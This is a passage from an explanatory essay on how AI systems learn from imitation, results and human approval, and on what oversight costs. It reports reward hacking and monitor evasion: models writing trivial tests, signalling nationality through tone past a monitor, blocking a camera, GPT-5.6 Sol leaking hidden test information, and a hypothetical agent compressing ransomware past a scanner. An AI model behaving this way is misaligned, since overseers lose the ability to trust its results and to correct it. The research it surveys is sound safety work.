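Go allows an unusually clean test of how much this ceiling matters, because the rules determine who has won and a program can play against itself as often as its computers allow. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and learned without any human games. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, taking about 0.4 seconds over each move. It then won 100 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Lee had started from human games, but it also had an older network design, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human data.

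For a fairer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. When tested on games between professionals, the network trained on human games chose the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. It also played better at first, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours of training.

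Better prediction of human moves had therefore stopped meaning better play. Some of AlphaGo Zero's departures from professional practice must have been improvements, and a training method that scored it on resemblance to professionals would have penalised it for them. It rediscovered several standard corner sequences and later abandoned some in favour of variations that human players hadn't known. It was also slow to understand "ladders", a pattern of captures that people learn as beginners. (One reservation is that the human-trained network learned from amateur games. A network trained only on the best professionals might have lasted longer.)

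A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same algorithm and architecture but also drew on human games and hand-designed features. Master had itself beaten top professionals 60–0. It surpassed human level despite starting from human examples because it was then trained by reinforcement learning.

### Language models start as imitators

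A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of mostly human writing. Foster and colleagues treat this as a form of imitation learning. Developers may then train the model to copy worked solutions, and after that apply *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known one, or runs tests on code.

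DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without first having it copy solutions. It applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, which has only learned to predict text. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), the model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its output in the required format, but nobody graded its reasoning. The model came to check its own work and reconsider its approach, and it did better on complex problems than comparable models that had only copied solutions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes these habits to the model's interaction with the training environment, since DeepSeek hadn't programmed them in.

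DeepSeek-R1-Zero had nevertheless already absorbed a great deal of human reasoning from text, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves. The usual algorithm makes this inheritance important. It's called group relative policy optimisation, and Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give its central calculation. The model writes several answers to a problem, and each receives a reward r of 1 if it's correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then adjusts the probability of each answer according to its advantage,

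advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to answer correctly next time. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. (Developers add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this shortage of rewards is especially severe when the subject or style of reasoning is new to the model. Reinforcement learning of this kind can only build on successes that the model already has some chance of producing.

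### New abilities or greater reliability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether models trained with reinforcement learning can solve any problems that their base models can't. They measured this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Whether a model ranks higher before or after reinforcement learning can depend on how many attempts it gets at each problem. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten test problems on any attempt. Its pass@1, the share of problems it solves on average in one attempt, is 5%, but its pass@256, the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts, is almost 100%. After reinforcement learning, the model might solve eight of the problems 90% of the time and never solve the other two. Its pass@1 would rise to 72%,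 while its pass@256 would fall to 80%.

Yue and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further by reinforcement learning on six sets of mathematics problems, and ran similar comparisons on coding and on questions about images. The versions trained by reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

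Because a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one test that the models could still solve. The base model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. The coding results show the same pattern, and it's very hard to pass a full set of tests by luck. The researchers also found that the trained models' solutions were ones the base model was already fairly likely to write. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions within its existing range, and often narrows that range.

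This would still give a reinforcement learner a large practical advantage. A base model that is right once in 256 attempts is useful to someone who wants one answer only if a checker can pick out the right one and the user is willing to pay for the other 255. Reliability matters even more in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it will do so about 90% of the time. Whether to call this a new ability is partly a matter of definition, because a model that could in principle finish a task is of little use if it can't do so in practice.

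Other researchers have disputed whether pass@k captures what models learn. Cai and colleagues mention studies that found improvements when they measured the reasoning as well as the answer, and another in which longer, carefully controlled training extended what models could solve. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined the structure of solutions to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 2, 5 and 8 can make 18 as 2 × 5 + 8. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and find solutions with arrangements of operations that hadn't appeared in training. This suggests they were reusing parts of solutions in new combinations, though they still struggled with certain lopsided arrangements.

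Reinforcement learning appears to help less when a problem calls for a new strategy. *OMEGA* (2025) used it to teach models pairs of mathematical skills separately, then tested them on problems that required both. Accuracy on the individual skills often exceeded 69%, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to the combined problems. On problems that required a qualitatively different approach from the training examples, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

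Results from 2026 suggest that a little imitation can determine whether reinforcement learning works. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models first copied solutions to problems with two linked parts. Reinforcement learning then made them much better at problems with three to five parts. When the copied examples included no linked problems, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the models had the separate skills. This conflicts with a 2025 experiment in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had. *Composition-RL* (2026) also reports that adding linked two-part problems to reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. Earlier training may have included enough chains of reasoning for reinforcement learning to build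 on in those models. That would reconcile the findings, but nobody has shown that it is the explanation.

Cai and colleagues addressed the problem of groups in which every answer is wrong. They gave each of five models up to 256 attempts at each problem to find those the model could barely solve or couldn't solve at all. They had the model copy a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near this limit, then returned to reinforcement learning. They repeated the cycle three times. On three mathematics tests, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points compared with the base models, while the new method raised it by 9.8 points. A few dozen demonstrations apparently enabled the models to solve problems that they couldn't learn to solve through ordinary reinforcement learning.

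All five of those models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues' largest had 32 billion, so these experiments don't establish a limit for much larger models trained with far more reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually give a model abilities its base model lacks. They also found that with each of six popular algorithms, pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts, which leaves plenty of room for improvement without any new abilities.

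If Yue and colleagues are right about current methods, a language model trained purely on results inherits most of its range from human text, just as an overseen one does. Dai's autonomous rivals would be more reliable than pure imitators, but removing supervision alone wouldn't free them from the limits of imitation.

### The "Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect AI systems' own experience to become far more important than human data. David Silver was the first author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Richard Sutton co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They argue that imitation can reproduce many human skills to a competent level but probably can't, by itself, produce superhuman ability across many important subjects. They add that useful human data is running out and can't contain discoveries people haven't made. A system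 trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago might attribute physical events to spirits. To do better, it would have to make predictions and test them against the world.

They propose agents that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions. A health assistant might track a user's sleep and heart rate, and a science agent might measure the strength of the materials it designs. Unlike a fixed collection of human examples, such data would improve as the agent improved.

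One of Silver and Sutton's main examples is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This supports Silver and Sutton's view that most later progress comes from experience. But AlphaProof began with human proofs, as DeepSeek's models began with human text. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems that learned almost entirely from experience were limited to games and other closed problems, and that human data gave later systems their breadth. The evidence so far favours imitation followed by experience over experience alone.

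Their argument also concerns imitation of people. An imitator is limited by its teacher, but an AI system can have a teacher that is better than people. Yue and colleagues examined a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. This model solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. AlphaGo Zero's network also learned by imitation, copying its own search procedure, which chose stronger moves than the network alone.

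Someone still has to produce the stronger teacher. DeepSeek-R1 owed its skill partly to reinforcement learning, and AlphaGo Zero's search depended on the rules of Go to determine who had won. Copying can spread an advance to other systems with little compute, but it can't by itself account for the original advance. Christiano's amplification would have to supply stronger teachers for problems with no final score.

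### Demonstration and evaluation

A developer who let systems learn only from human demonstrations would limit their performance, and the Go results show how large the loss can be. Having people evaluate what a system does doesn't necessarily impose the same limit. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each attempt, and the algorithm works the same way whether a program or a person provides it.

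If a human referee had declared the winner of each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games and made no mistakes, the program would have received the same rewards and learned the same strategy. At one minute per game, the job would have taken over nine years without a break. A developer could reduce this training burden of oversight by having the referee check a small sample of a computer's verdicts, as in Christiano's scheme.

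In real work, a referee rarely gets such an easy question. Separately, Silver and Sutton claim that people who rate an action before seeing its consequences will hold an agent back, because the agent can't discover strategies that its raters underrate. But they don't want to remove people from training. They count a user's report that a cake tasted good as experience of the world, and they suggest letting users' satisfaction determine which measurements an agent should try to improve. The head buyer could wait to rate the purchasing agent until the saddles had arrived and lasted through a winter.

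## Training on approval compared with training on results

A head buyer can judge a purchasing agent's order for saddles with hindsight, after seeing whether the saddles last a winter. She can also judge it with foresight, on the day the agent proposes it, by predicting how it is likely to turn out. The agent will learn different things from these two methods, even if she uses the same scale for both.

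Judging in hindsight lets her use facts she couldn't have known in advance. If an unfamiliar firm's saddles hold up, the agent gets credit for an order she might have refused. But it also rewards the agent for influencing whatever she will look at later. Suppose the agent suggests in March that the factory inspect incoming parts only for colour and size, and in April it orders cheap, weak saddles that pass. If April's low bill and clean inspection record count towards the reward for the March suggestion, training will teach the agent to weaken inspections before buying weak parts. This is *reward hacking*, obtaining a high reward in a way that the designers wouldn't want if they understood it.

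With foresight, she rates the March suggestion in March. She may fail to see the harm in it, but April's savings add nothing to its rating, so training doesn't favour it as preparation for buying weak saddles. But she will also give a good suggestion a low rating if she can't see its benefit.

### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method built on this distinction at Google DeepMind. The name is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is myopic because each action earns only its own immediate reward, while the approval is non-myopic because the overseer includes her estimate of how much the action will help later.

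In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s learns to choose the action a with the highest value of

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

A MONA agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of the action's future usefulness. Later rewards don't appear in the second formula, so training gives the agent no reason to set them up. It can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

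The method targets *multi-step* reward hacking, which requires at least two actions, like the weaker inspection and the cheap saddles. It does not address hacks that need only one action, such as flattering the person who gives the rating.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three artificial environments, giving both the same rewards. In the coding environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scored each test by a written rubric, giving 1 point if the test was both valid and correct, 0.3 if it was only one of these, and 0 otherwise. The rubric ignored whether the tests covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. It earned a high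 reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward but wrote better programs.

In the loan environment, the same kind of model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten version.

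The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning almost never triggered the monitor, yet scored higher than was possible without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through its tone. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The model described her finances favourably when she was Welsh, but when she was English it warned that she had very little disposable income. Swapping the nationalities and changing nothing else greatly reduced the model's score, which confirmed that it was using them. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the swap did not affect its score.

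The last environment was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost a hundredth of a point per move. The camera ended the round when it detected a box going in, so the designers expected one box per round. An agent trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one box.

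In the coding environment, the agent that earned less reward was the more capable one. But these environments were designed to reward cheating, and the language models took only two steps in each. The researchers also told the coding model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it solved the problems too well to have much left to learn. In another environment, two agents bid in auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce collusion. The agents tried several ways of colluding but didn't settle on any of them, perhaps because of problems with the learning setup, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

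### What short-sighted training gives up

In principle, MONA need not reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it produces an optimal agent if the overseer's estimate equals the reward an optimal agent could expect from that point on. If the estimate instead equals the reward a particular expert would get by taking over, the agent does at least as well as that expert. In each situation, it picks the best next action on the assumption that the expert will handle the rest, which can't be worse than doing what the expert would have done. This gives it an advantage over an imitation learner.

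Real overseers are less reliable. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played "Move 37", which top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer rating the move on sight would have given it a low rating. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They developed the method for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones, whose strategies pose limited dangers and whose hacks developers can usually detect and correct.

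The overseer could recover some of these moves by looking at what happens next, but Farquhar and colleagues found that this can bring the hacking back. In the loan environment, they kept training short-sighted but based approval on the result that a frozen copy of the model obtained from each rewritten application, instead of on the judge's opinion of it. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to it.

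Some compromises keep the overseer from seeing results. She can estimate how useful an action would be if the agent carried on from there, even if she doesn't know how she would finish the job herself. This lets the agent use more strategies, since people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have devised. She could also consult a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on the outcome. But traders who noticed the hidden signals in a loan application might correctly bet on a high reward without mentioning that the agent was cheating, and the overseer would then approve the hack.

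In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect judge in the grid environment with a learned one. In the data released with the original work, ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of rounds, while MONA with perfect approval never cheated and did the intended task in 99.9%. Heath confirmed these figures from that data without repeating the full training runs. Heath then trained simple classifiers to predict good and bad behaviour and used their predictions as the approval. The best resulting agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

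This apparently severe loss of ability may be weak evidence about learned approval. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most configurations only once. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might have made the agent competent, or taught it to block the camera.

### How much feedback people need to give

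If people had to evaluate every action with this much care, oversight would add an enormous burden to training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a model trained on a small number of human ratings could rate a very large number of actions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. Meanwhile, a neural network learned to assign rewards that would explain these choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the clips, it predicts that the person will prefer clip 1 with probability

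exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

For totals of 2 and 1, this gives about 73%. Training adjusts the network so that its predictions fit the choices people make. The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the network's output as the reward.

Christiano and colleagues chose tasks that already had a true reward, such as a game's score. They hid this reward from the agent and used it to measure the agent's performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. An agent trained on 1,400 comparisons that a program generated from the true reward did slightly better than one trained on that reward directly. The learned reward may have been more helpful because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually led to success.

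Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. In the driving game Enduro, people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the agent outperformed one that learned from the game's score with the same algorithm. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. With the same method, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, although nobody had a formula for a good backflip.

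The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. Human feedback was therefore already cheap, but it had to continue during training. In one test, a program stood in for the people and made all its comparisons at the start. An agent playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

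AI judges have since taken over much of the remaining human work. No person graded the tests in MONA's coding environment, but agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still exploited gaps in the rubric. Gao and colleagues, whose experiments Heath cites, found a related problem with learned reward models. When an agent trains against one, its performance, measured by a better standard, rises and then declines. More training can therefore make the agent worse unless the judge improves too.

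### Grading the steps or the answer

A long piece of reasoning is harder to judge than a backflip, which almost anyone can judge by watching it. Researchers have compared *outcome supervision*, which checks only the final answer, with *process supervision*, which checks each step towards it.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on primary-school mathematics. A model rewarded only for correct final answers got 23.5% of them wrong, and one trained to imitate complete human solutions got 22.3% wrong. But among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% of the first model's contained a mistaken step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. For a problem about how many face masks someone uses in two days, one solution said that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer, 12.

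The researchers also trained a grader to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be correct. They then used its scores to select the solutions the model learned from, instead of using every solution with the correct answer. This reduced wrong answers from 16.6% to 13.8% and mistaken reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%, with the grader also choosing among finished solutions in both cases. So the model learned more from the grader's judgement than from the exact outcome. The grader seems to have learned to recognise good reasoning, because its predictions agreed with human verdicts on the steps more often than with the final-answer labels it had trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics may be unusual, since bad reasoning in it seldom leads to a correct answer.

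Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. They collected 800,000 human judgments of individual steps and used them to train a grader to estimate the probability that every step in a solution was correct. When the grader chose among many solutions to each problem, its choice was correct 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

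The two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller graders trained on the same set. To save money, they used the large step-by-step grader to label these solutions instead of people. Process supervision again gave better results at every amount of data. But Lightman and colleagues used the graders only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Their results show that checking steps produces a better grader, but not how an agent would behave after long training against it.

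Developers use the term *alignment tax* for ability lost to a safer training method. Lightman and colleagues cite earlier work that measured such losses in language models after training on human feedback. They describe the tax on process supervision as negative, because this method, which people could check more easily, also performed better in their experiments. They didn't know how far this would hold outside mathematics, and *FindTheFlaws* (2025) still lists medicine, law, language and biology as areas where the question is open.

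*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that a learner can convert data with only a total reward for each attempt into data with a reward for each step, with little loss of statistical efficiency, provided the recorded attempts cover the relevant situations and actions well. The proof ignores factors that grow as a power of the number of steps, which could matter a great deal in a long task. Still, it suggests that final results aren't inherently much harder to learn from than step-by-step rewards. If so, process supervision may owe its success in mathematics partly to catching wrong reasoning that happens to give the right answer. Its value as a safeguard still depends on how developers use it. The agents in MONA's experiments received a reward at every step, and ordinary reinforcement learning still taught them to cheat.

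### When the overseer knows less than the system

A person checking primary-school mathematics understands it better than the model did in 2022. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied the opposite situation by having weak models supervise strong ones. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to find out how well it could do.

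*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes their measure of success as

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the student is the large model trained on the weak labels and the ceiling is the same model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that merely copied its supervisor's mistakes would recover none of it.

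Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on language tasks using labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, and GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. Their explanation is that GPT-4 already has a good idea of the task from its earlier training, so the labels only need to indicate which task is intended. When they also encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions, it recovered nearly 80% of the gap.

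In the example above, that would leave the student at 84%, six points below its ceiling, and that gap could still lose it a close contest. Burns and colleagues recovered far less when the task was to predict which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer. This result is the more worrying one for approval-directed agents, because they have to predict people's preferences. They concluded that simple training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further improvements.

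The experiment may also make supervision look easier than it will be. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, whereas a superhuman model's best knowledge might not resemble anything in human writing. A future model will also probably be very good at predicting human mistakes, so it could more easily learn to copy its overseer's errors.

Later work found limits of this sort. On an image-recognition benchmark, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that the share of the gap recovered fell steadily as the supervisor became weaker relative to the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical bounds on the student's errors, which depend on how well the supervisor handles new cases and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. It also recommends against training the student for too long, because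 the student begins to learn the supervisor's mistakes. A better supervisor therefore helps both by giving more accurate labels and by allowing longer training.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol's score measures

All these comparisons need a reliable measure of what a system can do, which can be hard to obtain when the system exploits its tests. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do software tasks that the model completes half the time.

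Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same test software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, Sol hid code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

METR's estimate of the time horizon depended heavily on how it counted these attempts:

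| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that this method puts Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But the method may underestimate Sol, which might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts in which it cheated leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and judged from other evidence that Sol was not far beyond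 the best existing models.

Suppose an overseen system never cheated and had a time horizon of 12 hours. Sol's time horizon is slightly shorter than that if its cheating counts as failure, and more than 20 times as long if it counts as success. A system trained on results may therefore seem better largely because it is better at passing tests, as was the case in MONA's coding environment. To find out, researchers need a separate measure that the system can't influence.

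Sol isn't a fully autonomous system, and METR's evaluation doesn't establish which part of its training led it to cheat. METR says cheating rates also depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks. A program that only fools its tests is useless to someone who wants working software, but a system that is good at finding unguarded shortcuts might use the same skill to break into a competitor's computers, which could benefit whoever runs it.

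Penalising every cheat that a monitor catches could make measurement even harder. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent, trained to make money, that starts sending ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, but further training against the scanner teaches the agent to get the code through by compressing it. METR took some reassurance from how openly Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI could detect such behaviour. It said it might worry more about a future model that appeared to misbehave much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

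### Which tasks put approval at a disadvantage

Uesato and colleagues suggest training on results when they can be measured reliably and completely, and on judgments of the process otherwise. Their example is the layout of a computer chip. A program can measure a layout's area and power consumption, while judging each design choice would take detailed expert knowledge. A developer who trained only on human approval here would probably end up with a less capable system for little benefit. But overseen systems can also learn from measured results, as long as people choose the measure and check that the system isn't gaming it. In this kind of work, an autonomous rival's advantage is limited to the time and effort those checks take.

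The measure also has to be complete, which is a stricter condition than being easy to obtain. It's easy to run tests on a program, but they may not cover everything the user needs. The purchasing agent's bill is easy to read, but it doesn't show whether the agent's suppliers mistreat their workers.

For work that only people can judge, such as a backflip or a useful explanation, a rival that trains on results has no exact outcome to use. It also needs human ratings, or a substitute such as sales or time spent on a website. Training on approval therefore sacrifices little ability at the task itself. A company that trains on approval could still lose customers to the rival, because an agent trained to increase sales may learn to manipulate people in ways that an overseer would refuse to approve.

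Training on approval does worst against training on results when the overseer can't judge the work in advance but can eventually see how it turns out. This might be true of a million lines of unfamiliar code or a business strategy that takes years to show results. If she rates the work in advance, the system can't learn strategies like Move 37, whose value she wouldn't recognize. If she waits for the results, it can learn to tamper with whatever she uses to measure success. AI assistants might help her understand more of the proposals, as Christiano hopes, and the weak-to-strong experiments suggest that a capable system can sometimes learn what she means despite her mistakes. Neither approach has been shown to work when the overseer is far less capable than the system.

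## Speed when a person must approve actions

Once developers have trained a system and put it to work, oversight can slow it down directly. Suppose an agent spends s seconds on each step, a share p of its steps need a person's approval, and each approval takes h seconds to arrive. A job of N steps then takes Ns seconds of work and Nph seconds of waiting. Dividing the total by Ns compares this agent with an identical one that never asks:

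slowdown = 1 + p × h / s.

If 1% of steps need approval and people take a minute to answer, an agent that takes one second per step will take 1.6 times as long to finish a job as it would without approvals. A newer model that takes 0.1 seconds per step will take 7 times as long, because it could have taken 600 steps in each minute of waiting instead of 60.

The newer model works ten times as fast, but the overseen agent's average time per step, including waiting, falls only from 1.6 seconds to 0.7. Even an infinitely fast model would average 0.6 seconds. To stay within Christiano's 1% overhead, the slower agent could request approval for about one step in 6,000 and the faster one for about one in 60,000, so approvals have to become rarer in proportion to the model's speed.

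If the agent works on other jobs while it waits, the limit becomes how quickly a person can review requests. Someone who spends ten seconds on each request, with 1% of steps needing approval, can keep up with ten steps a second across all agents. Beyond that, the owner has to find more reviewers, accept quicker reviews or require approval for fewer steps.

### Gwern and Drexler on keeping people in the loop

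In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern, an independent writer on AI and statistics, argues that competition will remove people from processes that require their approval. The essay contrasts tool AIs, which only supply information for people to act on, with agent AIs, which act for themselves. The economic half of the argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, no improvement to the program can make the whole process more than twice as fast. As the AI improves, a firm gains more by removing the person, and may even accept an AI that is worse in other respects. Gwern expects regulation and fear of rare disasters to slow this change, but not to remove the pressure for it.

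Agents also have an advantage in intelligence, because a system that can choose which examples to study, how long to think and which experiments to run will learn more from the same resources than one that can't. Where acting doesn't help, an agent can decline to act, so in principle it can match a tool that only gives advice.

This second half counts little against overseen systems. The purchasing agent can decide for itself which price lists to search and how long to compare quotes, while the head buyer approves only the spending. The agent then has most of the freedom that Gwern thinks makes a system more intelligent. Amdahl's law still limits the speed of ordering, because every order has to wait for the head buyer's approval.

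In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, K. Eric Drexler describes advanced AI as bounded services that work under human direction and can be as productive as a single autonomous agent. He considers how research and development produces AI systems and what tasks they perform, whereas earlier studies had mostly imagined a superintelligent system as a mind pursuing a goal. He expects these services to automate human work incrementally but perhaps thoroughly. At the factory, one service might forecast demand, another compare quotes and a third check contracts. The head buyer would decide what to ask for, and each service would stop when it finished.

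Dividing the work this way removes the need for approval within a task, but someone still has to connect the tasks. If each service runs for an hour and the head buyer spends a minute between them, she adds less than 2% to the total time. If each runs for a second, she is again the slowest part of the factory. She could let another service coordinate the rest, but as that service takes over more of her decisions, the collection behaves more like Gwern's agent. Drexler's proposal is most competitive when people can give large, well-defined assignments.

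### Whether a person's approval improves the result

Waiting for a person may still be worthwhile if she improves the decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how an AI system did alone, and how they did together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these systems are a reasonable stand-in for ones where a person must approve actions.

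Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by a Hedges' g of 0.64, which is roughly the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that shows both patterns with the same design. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. They suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it. Showing people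 the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference.

Most of these experiments measured qualities such as accuracy, so they don't show how well people prevent rare disasters. A head buyer who makes the average order slightly worse may still be worth having if she stops the one that would bankrupt the factory. Almost all the experiments had the person and the AI make the same complete decision. Only three divided the work between them in advance, as Drexler's approach would. Those combinations did better than either the person or the AI alone by 0.22 on average, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a loss.

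In advanced chess, where a person and a program play as a team, the person's role during the game has shrunk. According to Gwern's history, grandmasters in the late 1990s chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, weaker players were leaving most of the play to programs and choosing among the moves they suggested, which still helped the team a great deal. From around 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game, when they don't slow down play.

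In the factory, approval also lets the head buyer refuse an order when the agent has misunderstood what she wants. Approval doesn't serve this purpose in chess, because everybody agrees on what it means to win a game. Even if the agent were better than the head buyer at every part of purchasing, she might still know more about what she wants.

### What users of Claude Code approve

Later evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it used to ask permission for these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of the requests, and it described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. By August the figure was 97%, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026).

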